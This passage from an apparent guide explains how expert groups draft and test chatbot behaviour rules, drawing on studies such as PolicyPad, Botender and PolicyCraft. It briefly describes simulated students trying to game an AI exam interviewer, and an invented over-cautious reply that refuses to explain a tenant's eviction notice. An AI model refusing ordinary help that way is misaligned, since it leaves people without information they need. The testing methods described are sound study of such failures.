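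An earlier source of this idea is *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), which describes a Google tool for customizing chatbots. The tool had a model first explain how the original and rewritten replies differed, then turn the explanation into a rule. The rules captured the difference better with the explanation step than without it.

ConstitutionMaker shows three possible replies at each turn, and the user can praise, criticize or rewrite any of them. For praise and criticism, it suggests three reasons to choose from, or the user can write their own. Petridis and colleagues tested it with 14 employees of a large technology company who had all written prompts before. Each spent 20 minutes with the full tool and 20 with a version that showed one reply at a time and required them to write every rule themselves. They wrote an average of 6.78 rules per chatbot with the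 full tool and 4.42 with the other version, and 12 of the 14 preferred the full tool. But the researchers had encouraged everyone to write at least ten rules per chatbot, so the difference may mostly reflect how easy it was to work toward that target, and it isn't evidence that the longer lists were better.

Of the 95 rules that participants wrote with the full tool, 40 came from praise, 28 from criticism, 14 from writing by hand and 13 from rewritten replies. Participants found rewriting cumbersome, yet PolicyPad builds on this feature, the least used in its predecessor. Rewriting may suit professionals better, since a therapist, for example, has years of practice at finding the right words for a client but little at drafting rules, and a group can share the work. An organizer might still let participants comment briefly on a reply when rewriting it would take too long.

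A rewritten reply also leaves the model to infer much of the intended rule. Suppose a lawyer deletes a sentence that tells a tenant to withhold rent. The rule could be never to suggest withholding rent, never to recommend any action, or not to recommend anything before learning where the tenant lives. All three would explain the edit, and the group can find out which one it wants only by looking at other cases.

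The same difficulty arises with praise. One ConstitutionMaker user liked that a vacation chatbot had asked about his budget, and he chose that reason from the tool's suggestions. The tool then produced a rule to ask for the budget before offering options. The chatbot had been gathering broader context, but under the new rule it asked only about the budget. Petridis and colleagues describe such overly specific rules as rare.

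### Did the experts agree with the proposals or defer to them?

Participants in the PolicyPad study accepted 100% of the rules the tool proposed. Feng and colleagues don't report how many rules it proposed, so there could have been a handful or dozens.

Participants' comments suggest that the proposals were useful. P17, a lawyer, said they helped when thoughts were hard to put into words. P10, a therapist, thought they could save a lot of time because the group could make its priorities clear without perfecting its edits to a reply. P10's group started slowly but drafted much faster once it began getting ideas from the proposals.

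ConstitutionMaker provides some indirect evidence that people are selective about a tool's suggestions. Participants picked a suggested reason 37 of the 40 times they praised a reply, but wrote their own reason 20 of the 28 times they criticized one. People with a specific complaint seem to prefer to put it in their own words. A PolicyPad group has already expressed its complaint by editing the reply, so it isn't surprising that the group would accept a rule that restates that complaint.

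But deference could also explain why the groups rejected none of the proposals. They had 25 minutes, accepting took less effort than writing an alternative, and the participants were already reluctant to challenge one another. P7, a therapist, liked the proposals "even if they weren't necessarily dead on", because they prompted ideas for other rules. So at least some acceptances didn't mean that the group endorsed the wording. Similarly, a ConstitutionMaker user described a generated rule as about 50% of the way to what he wanted and easy to build on.

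Acceptance probably meant that a proposal was good enough to keep working on. This is fine if the group does keep working on it. But if everyone moves on to the next case, an imperfect rule may stay in the draft, and later readers may mistake it for the experts' considered view.

A few habits would reduce this risk. Before looking at the proposed rule, one member can say in a sentence what the edit was for. After accepting the rule, the group can restore the original reply, regenerate it under the new rule and check whether the result resembles the edited version. The group can also mark the rule as machine-written until somebody has tried it on a second case. To learn more, researchers could record how many accepted rules remain in the final draft, or include some proposals that don't fit the edit and see whether anyone objects.

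### A constructed example: three versions of a legal-advice rule

The rules and model replies in the example below are invented, though the second version borrows from rules that legal groups wrote in the PolicyPad study.

A tenant writes, "My landlord taped a three-day notice to pay or quit to my door this morning. I'm $900 behind. What does it mean?" The tenant doesn't mention a location.

The group's first draft has one rule: "Do not give legal advice. Tell users with legal problems to consult a lawyer." The model replies: "I'm sorry you're dealing with this. I can't give legal advice, so please contact a lawyer about your notice." The group wanted to stop the model from telling people what to do, but hadn't considered that the rule might also stop it from explaining a document. One member flags the reply, and the group rewrites the rule.

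The second version can draw on two ideas from the real sessions. One group wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Another required users to give their jurisdiction before the model gave full answers. The second version reads: "Explain legal documents and the user's options, but leave decisions about what to do to a lawyer. Ask which state or country the user lives in before answering."

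Now the model replies, "I can help you understand this notice. Which state or country do you live in?" A member answers the question in the sidebar and gets a clear explanation. The rule works for a tenant who writes back, but this tenant has three days, has learned nothing from the first reply and may not return until the evening. The group decides the wait is unacceptable and edits the rule again.

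The third version keeps the text and adds an exception: "If the user has only days to act or could lose their home, first explain what the document usually means and where to find urgent help. Ask for the location in the same reply." The model replies: "This notice usually means that your landlord wants you to pay the overdue rent or move out within three days. It usually isn't a court order, and in most of the US a landlord needs one to evict you. Call a legal aid office today, because your landlord may be able to start a court case once the deadline passes. Which state are you in? The rules differ."

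The group saves this version and reads the model's replies to its other cases. A business owner who asks about removing an adviser, with no deadline, should still get the question about location first. A founder who has to sign a contract by Friday is a harder case. The founder has "only days to act", so the exception lets the model describe the contract in general terms before it knows which law governs it. The group might narrow the exception to people who could lose their home or liberty. It should also recognize that an explanation that holds in most of the country may mislead a tenant who lives somewhere else, and that some lawyers would not accept that risk in exchange for an earlier answer.

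The real group's rule required a jurisdiction only before "full" responses, which left room for a partial answer. The constructed second version removes that option. Another real group told the model not to help at all if it couldn't obtain essential details such as the location and date of an offense. A group that tested this rule on the tenant's message would probably notice the problem quickly.

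The group could also have reached its third version by editing the second reply so that the explanation came first. A model might then have proposed the rule "Explain the document before asking for the location", which fixes the reply to the tenant but omits the deadline, the reason for the change. Under that rule, the business owner would get a general explanation before the model knew which law applied. This fits what eight professionals told Petridis and colleagues in a preliminary workshop, that chatbots generally followed rules better when the rules stated both what should happen and when.

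### Policy Projector: one practitioner and a map of outputs

A different approach is to have one person look over many outputs at once. In *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2024) present Policy Projector, a tool they developed at Apple for people who write safety rules for AI features. It shows each case, made up of a user's input and the model's output, as a dot on a map, with similar outputs close together.

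The practitioner looks for groups of dots that need a rule and defines a region, or "concept" in the paper's terms, by giving it a name and a short description. A language model then finds the cases that belong to the concept. Finally, the practitioner attaches an if-then rule to one or more concepts. In one of the paper's examples, if an output contains both medical advice and an endorsement, the model should remove the endorsement and add a source. A rule can also block an output or put a warning before it.

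Policy Projector removes or adds content by training a small adjustment to the model's internal processing, rather than by using a system prompt. The training uses a few examples and takes about 24 seconds. In tests on five concepts that practitioners wanted to suppress, an automated judge found the unwanted content in 72% of the original outputs and 31% of the adjusted ones. As with a system prompt, the model may still produce a bad output even when the rule is sound.

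Lam and colleagues evaluated the tool with 12 Apple employees who worked on generative AI safety. They call the participants experts, but the field was young and the participants averaged 0.9 years of experience with this kind of policy. In a 60-minute session, each participant wrote rules for an imagined feature that summarizes emails and text messages. The map contained 400 messages written by people trying to provoke bad behavior, along with a model's summaries.

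The participants first spent five minutes looking for gaps in a familiar list of harm categories, and four of the 12 found none. They then explored the map for five minutes, and all 12 found gaps they hadn't mentioned before. The map may well have helped, but everyone used it second, so some of the new ideas could have come from more time to think.

The 12 participants wrote 24 rules using 43 concepts, including 31 they had defined themselves. Ten rules blocked an output, ten added a warning and four suppressed content. Eleven participants found the tool helpful for writing rules, and ten found it expressive enough. One participant wanted summaries to include threats, with a warning, because a person in physical danger needs to know about it. The version in the study could join concepts only with "and", so this participant's rule applied only to messages that were violent, graphic, interpersonal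 and threatening all at once. A later version added "or" and "not".

These are employees' opinions of their own company's new tool after about half an hour of use. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been biased in the tool's favor and that the study can't support reliable quantitative conclusions about whether it leads to better policies.

The model's sorting of cases into concepts was useful but rough. For ten of the participants' concepts, the researchers compared the model's choices with one author's labels on 300 examples. About 67% of the cases the model put in a concept belonged there, and the model found 99% of the cases that belonged. The 99% figure is probably too high for the whole map, because the sample included only a small share of the cases the model had left out.

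### When a few discussed cases work better than a map

A map is attractive to a developer with a large collection of real conversations. One of the Apple participants welcomed being able to see more than "the cherry-picked examples that people will present in policy meetings". The researchers envision maps of millions of cases, but they demonstrated the tool only on hundreds and say it needs further work to scale.

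The first obstacle for a workshop is reading time. A person who spends 20 seconds on each case would need more than two hours to read 400 cases and almost 17 hours to read 3,000. The user of a large map therefore reads the names of regions and a sample of the cases, and relies on a model to sort the rest. This works reasonably well for content that is easy to recognize, such as racial slurs, but less well when an expert has to read the whole exchange to see what is missing, such as a tenant's deadline or a risk that a therapy client has mentioned only indirectly.

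A small set is also better when people haven't yet agreed on what a good reply looks like. Two of the Apple participants separately created a concept called bullying. One defined it as abusive content intended to make an individual feel bad, and the other as content that affects the user's mental health. Sad news from a friend could fit the second definition but not the first. The participants worked alone, so neither had reason to notice the difference. A group discussing one message would have been more likely to find it.

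A map becomes more useful once the group has a rule it believes in, because the group then needs to know how often the rule applies and what else it affects. Lam and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional meeting about a rule that warns users about requests involving flag-burning. A news report has triggered the warning, so the team considers limiting it to messages that advocate flag-burning. It checks the change against the map and finds messages that would lose their warning even though they come from countries where flag-burning is illegal. The team decides to keep the original rule. It seems sensible to discuss a few cases in depth and then search a larger set for cases that the new rule handles badly, though no one has tested this combination in a real meeting.

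### Common failures

Groups can spend much of a session debating wording. Sometimes the debate is worthwhile, since a single word such as "full" may decide whether a tenant gets an answer. To find out, the group can try both phrasings on the model. If the replies differ in a way that matters, the group should discuss the wording. If they don't after several tries, it can keep either phrasing and move on. Members who still care about the sentence can leave a note in a drafting block for whoever edits the final document.

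Another mistake is to fix one case at a time. A ConstitutionMaker user wanted more hotel suggestions, so he told the chatbot to provide at least ten recommendations. Later in the same conversation he wanted a decisive answer and told it to give only one. The chatbot then alternated between the two. Another participant thought it might be better to go through a whole conversation as a user before writing the rules. Petridis and colleagues also warn that a model may stop applying older rules as the list grows, so adding a rule for every bad reply can cause problems even when the rules don't conflict.

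A narrow fix can also make the original problem worse. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) describes a chatbot that questions physics students without revealing whether their answers are right. It went through eight versions and more than 40 scripted conversations in about a week. When the instructions listed forbidden phrases of praise, the chatbot praised students more. It also reused a single worked example from its prompt in unrelated conversations. Cho wrote both the simulated students and the scoring rules, and models from the same family played the chatbot and the students, so other chatbots may react differently. Still, a group that adds "never say X" or a model answer to its instructions should test more than the case that led to the change.

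Finally, people may discuss replies that the others can't see. This happened in the PolicyPad study when groups had only the simpler editor. One therapist asked to share her screen, and another asked a colleague who was describing a reply to share it so that they could all work from the same one. Both groups ended up pasting replies into a drafting block. The problem is easy to miss because each regeneration can produce different text. Two people may have the same case open and disagree about whether the model was too blunt, without realizing that they are reading different replies. Anyone who raises a problem should first paste the exact reply into the shared document, with the name of the case and the version of the draft that produced it.

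## Writing test cases that expose weak rules

A rule can work on every case a group has read and still fail on a real user's message. The group wrote the rule with those cases in mind, so good replies to them are weak evidence about other messages. Someone has to write cases designed to expose the rule's weak points before users find them.

### Why people test too narrowly

People without AI training tend to keep adjusting a prompt until one conversation goes well. *Botender* draws on several studies of this habit, including *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023). An edit that fixes one conversation can break another that the writer fixed earlier or never considered.

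Professional software teams do this too. *Prototyping with Prompts* (2024) describes 13 sessions in which product managers, designers and engineers worked on a tool for writing advertisements. Every team relied on examples from existing campaigns. One product manager was amazed at how much the model could do with a single example, but noticed that everything it produced resembled that example. The manager also doubted that the product was ready for release, because the team had tried so few kinds of input.

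People may also think mostly of requests that should be approved. *EDGEGEN* (2026) compares ten cases that people had selected for an airline's customer-service agent with ten that a model generated. The human set was mostly about requests the agent should approve. None of its cases tested whether the agent would deny compensation to a customer who wasn't eligible, while four of the generated cases did. In another generated case, a customer who wants to cancel and rebook claims that the flight has already left or been badly disrupted, and the agent has to check this before changing anything. Ten cases per set is a small sample, but the gap is plausible because someone writing a refund rule is likely to imagine a customer who is owed a refund.

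### How a rule works in Botender

Botender was built for communities on Discord, a chat platform where each community has its own server, divided into channels. Each rule in Botender has a *trigger*, which describes when the bot should act, and an *action*, which describes what it should do. When someone posts a message, one model compares it with all the triggers and picks the most relevant rule, if there is one. A second model then writes a reply based on that rule's action. If the bot misbehaves, members can see which rule it used and decide whether the trigger or the action needs work.

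Members use a web page to propose new rules or edits to existing ones. The page also shows test cases and the bot's replies to them. Each proposal has its own discussion thread on Discord, and by default three members must vote for it before anyone can put it into effect. Because members can work at different times and have no facilitator to suggest what to test next, Botender generates test cases itself.

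### Three faults and a case for each

The system looks for three faults that people without AI training often miss. The rules below are based on examples in the paper, but the messages are invented.

**Ambiguous wording** lets people approve the same rule while reading it in different, reasonable ways. For example, members might all approve the rule "When someone uses inappropriate language, remind them to be respectful." Testing it on the message "That was a damn good show, you absolute legends" would expose their disagreement. If the bot scolds the sender, members who had only insults in mind will think it misread the rule, while those who don't want any swearing will think it did well.

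**Wording that is too narrow** ties the rule to details that don't capture its purpose. Suppose the rule is "When a message contains 'idiot', 'moron' or 'loser', ask the sender to be kind." Someone writes to another member, "Nobody here likes you. Do us all a favor and leave." The message contains none of those words, so the bot doesn't respond. The same rule can also make the bot wrongly ask for kindness from a member who writes, "I felt like such an idiot when I forgot my own birthday."

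**Unintended effects on the community** can follow even when a rule is clear and the bot obeys it exactly. One example is the rule "When someone asks a question that the FAQ answers, tell them to read the FAQ before posting." A newcomer writes, "Hi all, just joined! How do I sign up for Friday?" The bot tells them to read the FAQ before posting, and they might not post again. Wikipedia had a similar problem when bots that volunteers had built to undo likely vandalism also drove away new contributors.

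The last fault is the hardest to find by rereading a draft, because nothing is wrong with the rule's wording. It also matters outside online communities. A rule that makes a mental health chatbot recommend a therapist in every reply is easy to follow, but it could put off users who have just explained that they can't afford one.

### How the algorithm finds a revealing case

Botender runs a separate search for each fault, using the same sequence of steps:

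1. **Detector.** A model reads the rule and picks out suspect phrases. In the search for narrow wording, it first infers the rule's broader goal, then lists situations that fit the goal but that the wording leaves out.
2. **Generator.** A model writes a message that should expose the problem and chooses a channel for it. The message has to sound like something a member might really post.
3. **Bot.** The bot answers under the current draft. The generator couldn't know what the answer would be, so it may have predicted a failure that doesn't happen.
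4. **Evaluator.** A model reads the message and the answer and decides whether they show the fault clearly enough for a person to see it without an explanation. It rejects the case if they don't.
5. **Selector.** The surviving cases from all three searches go into one pool. A model picks the five most likely to make people reconsider the rule, avoiding near-duplicates.

In the rule about inappropriate language, the detector might pick out the word "inappropriate", and the generator might then write the message about the damn good show. The evaluator could reject the case if the bot ignores the swearing, since most people would expect that. If the bot scolds the sender, the case has a good chance of reaching the group.

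The evaluator saves people from reading about problems that don't occur in the bot's replies. But it checks only one reply to each message, so it will usually miss a problem that occurs one time in three, such as scolding the sender. The selector is biased the other way, making failures look more common than they are, because it is told to prefer provocative cases. A group therefore shouldn't use the set to estimate how often a rule fails, even if all five replies are bad.

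### The 90-person experiment

The researchers tested whether these cases are more useful than ordinary ones. They recruited 90 people online who had experience with communities such as Discord servers or Slack workspaces, and paid them $5 each for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. They prepared nine bot prompts, three for each fault, and randomly assigned one to each participant, so ten people reviewed each prompt.

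Participants saw two sets of five cases in random order, without knowing which was which. One set came from Botender's algorithm. The other came from a baseline in which a model received the prompt and wrote five realistic test cases, with a note on the problem each might reveal. The baseline did not search for specific faults, check the bot's replies, or select the best cases.

| Participants' rating of each case | Botender, mean | Ordinary cases, mean |
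|---|---|---|
| It reveals ways to improve the bot's instructions | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| People may disagree about whether the reply is appropriate | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Both differences were statistically significant, though the researchers call them small. Participants also rated Botender's sets as covering a more comprehensive and diverse range of problems. When they had to choose the set that revealed more problems, most chose Botender's. One participant called the ordinary cases "more cut and dry", and another said they showed the bot doing its job correctly.

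This is decent evidence that searching for particular faults produces more thought-provoking cases than asking a model for test cases in general, but it is weaker evidence about real drafts. The researchers chose the nine prompts to contain the same faults the algorithm looks for, so the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm performs on a sound rule, where it might send people looking for problems that hardly matter. Participants also didn't revise the prompts, so we don't know whether the cases would have led them to write better ones.

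The result on disagreement is based on participants' predictions of whether other people would disagree. The experiment didn't measure whether they did. The ten people who reviewed each prompt could have been asked whether each reply was appropriate, and their answers compared to see how often they differed. Such predictions can be wrong, since people may expect disagreement over swearing that nobody minds, or assume that everyone shares their view of a joke.

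Ordinary cases are still worth having, to check that exceptions added for difficult messages haven't spoiled the replies to simple ones.

### Measuring disagreement directly

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 alternative university rules on speech about harm or violence, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to precise legal tests. They also paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. They then asked 30 US adults, balanced between Democrats, Republicans and independents, for their own judgments of whether each rule permitted each case and whether it prohibited it.

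The researchers scored disagreement over a case as

d = 4*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the average judgment that the rule permits the case. An even split gives a score of 1 and full agreement gives 0. If 27 of the 30 people think that the rule permits the case and three think that it doesn't, *p* is 0.9 and the score is 0.36. A rater who can't tell what the rule implies counts as half a yes, so a rule that confuses everyone also gets a high score. The average over all the cases is the rule's ambiguity score.

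A workshop of three people is too small for this calculation, but it can borrow a method the researchers used in other parts of the project. They gave GPT-5 two rules on the same subject and asked for situations that would comply with one and violate the other. A group choosing between two phrasings could do the same with its drafts. If the model can't produce a realistic message that would be handled differently under the two phrasings, the choice probably doesn't matter much.

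The experiment had people judge real controversies, however, so it doesn't show that people disagree about the situations GPT-5 invents. Dong and colleagues also tried replacing the human raters with a model playing various stakeholders. The simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ones, which the researchers call moderate. This method worked much better than asking a model directly how ambiguous a rule is, but the correlation is too weak for a group to conclude that a rule is clear because simulated readers agree about it.

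### Re-running old cases after an edit

A revealing case is most useful if the group keeps it for regression testing and runs it again after later edits.

Suppose the community adds "unless the tone is friendly" to its rule about inappropriate language. The bot stops scolding the member who praised the show. But in an older test case, someone tells a newcomer, "lol you're so damn useless :)", and the bot now allows that too, perhaps because of the smiley. A group that checked only the case it was fixing would have considered the edit a success.

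In Botender, members save a case by giving the bot's reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and others can add their votes. Anyone who edits a rule must run a test before saving the edit. The test regenerates the replies to all the saved cases and produces new cases aimed at the revised wording. The editor must then vote on at least one of them. Members must also vote on a saved case before they can support putting the proposal into effect.

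The researchers set the minimum at one vote to make people look at the bot's behavior without making editing tedious, and a community can raise it. With only one vote required, somebody in a hurry can approve the easiest reply and never open the one that got worse. The old votes won't reveal the problem, because they were for different text.

### When one model writes, takes and marks the test

GPT-4.1 powers all of Botender's steps as well as the bot, so the generated cases reflect what one model identifies as difficult. If GPT-4.1 doesn't recognize a phrase as an insult in a particular community, the detector may overlook it, the generator won't use it, and the bot will miss it when a member uses it. A community can describe itself to make the cases more relevant, and members can enter cases by hand, but neither helps with a problem that nobody has thought of.

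Generating test messages without showing the model the rule can help expose the rule's weaknesses. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) does this for limits on what AI agents may do in different departments of a company. A model wrote requests that employees would plausibly make, regardless of the limits, and 46 exceeded them. The researchers reviewed these, expanded three limits, and clarified the company policy in two places. When they generated the requests again, three exceeded the limits.

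That 93% drop is less impressive than it sounds, because looser limits are harder to exceed. The requests were useful because they exposed ordinary work the policy had failed to cover. A search that starts from the rule's wording, as Botender's does, is less likely to find such omissions. But a model invented the employees, so the method widens the range of cases without showing what real users would ask.

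For a workshop, it makes sense to collect test cases in both ways. The facilitator can ask one model to read the draft and write messages that would expose the draft's faults, and ask another, which hasn't seen the draft, to write messages that tenants or therapy clients might send. Using models from different developers should reduce the number of cases that both miss, though models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same ones.

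### Conversations longer than one message

Botender's bot replies once to a single message and has no memory of earlier ones, so the test cases don't include follow-ups. This is a serious gap for a chatbot that gives advice. Such a chatbot may decline to tell a tenant what to do, then do so when the tenant asks for the third time. It may also ask for the tenant's location and fail to use the answer four messages later.

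*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes how developers tested whole conversations for an exam in which a model interviews students by chat. They simulated five students who took the exam honestly and six who tried to game it, for example by demanding the answer. They ran 619 automated checks on the conversations, including checks for whether the interviewer had revealed reference material or given in to a student who asked for the answer. When they revised the prompts mid-semester, the weaker honest simulated students began to get the wrong grades. The developers caught this by re-running the conversations and fixed it before the new version reached real students.

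The developers could automate so much because they knew what grade each simulated student should get. A group writing rules for a mental health chatbot can automate a few checks, such as whether a reply to someone in danger includes a crisis line, but a person still has to judge whether the model dismissed the user's feelings. Passing such tests also gives reassurance mainly about the kinds of users the developers thought to simulate.

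### Rules that conflict with each other

Botender examines one rule at a time, and one user asked for test cases that reveal conflicts between triggers. Conflicts between rules are likely to matter more in a behavior policy, because a model with the whole policy in its system prompt has to follow all the rules at once, whereas Botender's bot picks a single rule for each message.

Suppose one rule requires short replies to distressed users, and another requires giving tenants every option that could save their home. Each may work well on cases that involve only that rule. Then someone writes, "I'm shaking. They're evicting me tomorrow. What can I do?" The model can't fully obey both rules, and the group hasn't said which matters more.

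Some conflicts are visible in the text before anyone runs a test. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the written rules in two standard tests of customer-service agents, one for an airline and one for a retailer. Cao checked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on something unstated. Cao found 17 gaps, and five of them had affected the results when Cao looked at how three models had behaved.

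In one of these, the airline's rules forbid changes to basic economy flights but let those passengers upgrade to another cabin, where changes are allowed. The rules don't specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some models allowed this and others refused, and both readings were defensible. The maintainers of the test later revised two tasks that depended on this gap, permitting the two-step change in one and refusing it in the other, but they left the rule as it was. A workshop can make the same mistake by agreeing on what to do in each case without writing down the principle that connects the cases.

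The two gaps in the retailer's rules did no harm because its software blocked the disputed actions. A chatbot that only gives advice has no software to stop a bad answer, so preventing one depends more on its written rules.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for conflicts on a much larger scale, testing twelve leading models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a model to put one value ahead of another. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, they violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often, so disagreement between models is an easy way to find passages in a specification that need attention. It is only a screening method, because models may also disagree due to differences in training, or all make the same mistake.

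A small group can do something similar. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and a model can quickly write a message for each pair that brings both rules into play. The group can run each message several times on two or three models and read the cases where the replies differ most. It should then decide which rule takes priority and add that to the draft. This won't catch problems that arise only when three rules interact. Ten rules make 120 combinations of three, so a long policy will always contain some that nobody has tested.

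## Bringing out disagreements and sorting them

Two people can approve the same rule and still want different behavior from a model. Testing the rule on cases reveals such disagreements, but the group then has to work out what they are about. Rewording the rule can settle a disagreement over what it means, but not one over how to treat someone who needs help.

### How people agree on a rule and split over a case

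In the 2023 legal-advice workshops, for example, the lawyers mostly favored legal information over legal opinions. According to Cheong and colleagues, the lawyers counted something as an opinion if it judged the user's own case, recommended an action, predicted who would win, or weighed risks against rewards. So a model could explain that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington, but not that a user who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking may have committed the offense.

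The lawyers also disagreed about follow-up questions. Several wanted the model to ask for missing facts, as a lawyer does in a first call with a client. One objected that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them takes legal judgment: "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer." All of them could have accepted the rule "Give information, not opinions" and still disagreed about whether a model that asks a tenant about the lease, the notice and the last payment is following it.

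The legal system has the same trouble. In 1966 a Connecticut court ruled that publishing a booklet about trusts and taxes amounted to giving an unauthorized legal opinion. Texas gives its court staff pairs of examples showing what they may and may not tell people. For instance, staff may explain how to file a small claims action, but not whether a civil action would be better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that detailed examples are similarly useful for guiding AI, because it is hard to predict how a model will apply an abstract principle to a new case.

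### Wording disagreements and verdict disagreements

In a *wording disagreement*, people agree on how the model should handle a case but differ on what the written rule requires. In a *verdict disagreement*, they differ on how the model should handle the case, regardless of what the rule says.

In an invented example, three clinicians write the rule "Offer emotional support, but do not act as a therapist." They test it on the case of a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who checks the stove 20 times a night and faces an eight-month wait for treatment. The user asks for an exercise to start with. The model suggests checking the stove once, leaving the kitchen and putting up with the anxiety for ten minutes. This is a simple form of exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for OCD.

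Suppose all three clinicians think the model should have left the exercise to a professional. Two read the rule as forbidding the exercise, but the third thinks the rule allows it because self-help books contain similar exercises. This disagreement is about wording, and the group can fix it by adding "do not suggest treatment exercises". One of the mental health groups in the PolicyPad study wrote a similar rule, which told the model to defer to a human therapist once there were signs that the user needed a treatment such as exposure and response prevention.

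Now suppose all three read the rule as forbidding the exercise, but one thinks eight months is too long to leave someone without help. This is a verdict disagreement, and no change of wording will resolve it. If the group replaced "do not act as a therapist" with "stay within appropriate limits", all three might accept the new text, but they would have hidden the disagreement from themselves and left the model to decide what is appropriate.

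Disagreements about the rule and disagreements about the case are easy to confuse in conversation because both may start with someone saying "I don't think that's right." People can tell them apart by asking about the rule and the case separately.

### How PolicyCraft separates the two questions

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyCraft*, present a web tool that does this. They designed it for communities that write rules for their own members, such as university classes and online forums. When someone thinks a rule has a flaw, they attach a case to it and give three pieces of information:

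1. A **label** for what the current rule does with the case: allow it, disallow it, or leave it ambiguous.
2. A **vote** on whether the community should ideally allow the case. The options are allow, disallow and unsure.
3. A **reason** for the vote. People who are unsure can give reasons on both sides.

Other members can then vote too, and they can change the label if they read the rule differently. Votes are only about the case, so they still count after somebody rewrites the rule. Because each label is specific to a case and a rule, the same case can have different labels under different rules. Nobody can edit a case once it is posted, so each vote still refers to the story the voter read.

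If the label and the majority vote differ, a yellow alert suggests editing the rule to match the vote. If the label is "ambiguous" but most people voted to allow or disallow the case, the alert suggests clarifying the rule. No alert appears when most voters are unsure, because the group needs to discuss the case before using it to judge a rule. Anyone can edit a rule, but they must review the labels of all the cases attached to the rule before submitting the change.

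A workshop of three people that borrows this procedure should have each person label the cases separately. PolicyCraft keeps one shared label for each case under a given rule, so a member who reads the rule differently overwrites the previous reading. Separate labels preserve those differences, which are the clearest sign of a wording disagreement. The workshop should also consider how close a vote is, because PolicyCraft's alert depends on the majority and could lead to the same advice for a vote of 11 to 9 as for 19 to 1. If nine people object to the outcome, they have a verdict disagreement with the other eleven, and editing the rule to suit the eleven won't end it.

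The table below adapts the procedure to a model's replies. The label shows whether the draft allows the reply, and the vote shows whether the voter finds the reply acceptable.

| Label | Votes on the reply | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft allows it | Most accept it | None | Keep the case for regression tests |
| Draft allows it | Most reject it | The rule is too loose | Tighten the rule and rerun the case |
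| Draft forbids it | Most accept it | The rule is too strict | Add an exception or drop the rule |
| Draft forbids it | Most reject it | The model didn't follow the rule | Regenerate the reply several times, then try a clearer instruction |
| Ambiguous, or members' labels differ | Most vote the same way | Wording disagreement | Rewrite the rule until everyone gives the same label |
| Any | Most are unsure | Missing facts or an unfamiliar situation | Add facts or ask someone who knows, and leave the rule alone for now |
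| Any | Divided | Verdict disagreement | Compare reasons and try variations of the case before editing |

PolicyCraft has no alert for a reply that the draft forbids and most people reject. It doesn't need one, because a course rule can be good even if a student breaks it. In a workshop, though, the model writes its replies under the draft, so a forbidden reply means that the instruction isn't working.

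When members' labels differ and so do their votes, it makes sense to discuss the verdict first, because the group can't choose the right wording until it knows what the rule should achieve.

### When people lack the facts

Some disagreements arise because the case is ambiguous. If a user writes "I can't do this anymore", one clinician may imagine a stressful job and another a suicide risk. They might agree on how to respond if they knew which it was.

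In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a way to tell this problem apart from a difference in viewpoint. People first judged each item alone, using a tool that measured how uncertain each person was and how far the group's judgments differed. Items that left individuals uncertain got more context. A new group judged the items on which people disagreed, then discussed them to produce guidelines. The two test tasks were rating how similar two words are and how toxic online comments are.

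Each remedy reduced the problem it was meant for. Among the 10% of items with the most individual uncertainty, context reduced uncertainty by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, the guidelines from discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. But when the researchers added context to every item, disagreement rose by 2.06% and 3.54%, possibly because people who learn more about a case become surer of opposite views.

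In a simulation, choosing the remedy item by item reduced both kinds of uncertainty on average, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant once the researchers included the items that got no remedy. Rating words and comments is also simpler than judging advice to a person in distress. Still, the order seems right for a workshop. Before the group debates a case, the facilitator can ask whether anyone's vote depends on a fact the case leaves out. If so, the group can write two versions of the case and vote on each. It may also decide that the model should ask the user for the missing fact.

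### The PolicyCraft field study

Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft in two university classes, where 68 students wrote rules for using generative AI in their own coursework. The cases described student conduct, such as copying code from an AI assistant without understanding it, rather than model outputs. No model followed the students' rules, so the study is evidence about how people reach agreement on rules, not how well rules steer a model.

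The study lasted three days. In each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to either the full version of PolicyCraft or a simpler tool for writing, editing and discussing rules. Students with the simpler tool could mention cases in discussion but had no case pages, labels, case votes or AI assistants. Both versions started with the same three rules from the instructors, and the full version also had two sample cases for each rule.

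Students spent 45 minutes of the first class learning and using their tool. They used it at least three more times before the next class, taking at least seven actions each time, one of which had to be creating or editing a rule. Instructors graded them on participation, not on what they wrote. In the second class, each group voted anonymously on which rules should become course policy.

| | Class 1, simpler tool | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, simpler tool | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
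|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average vote entropy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

"Majority support" was a demanding standard, requiring a rule's upvotes minus its downvotes to exceed half the number of students in the group. If all 20 students in a group voted, a rule needed at least 16 upvotes, because a 15 to 5 vote gives a margin of exactly half the group.

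In Class 2, the percentages make the difference between the tools look larger than the counts do. The PolicyCraft group produced eight well-supported rules and the group with the simpler tool produced seven. The groups differed mainly in how many of their rules fell short, with three from the PolicyCraft group and 12 from the other. In Class 1, PolicyCraft students produced twice as many well-supported rules as the other group.

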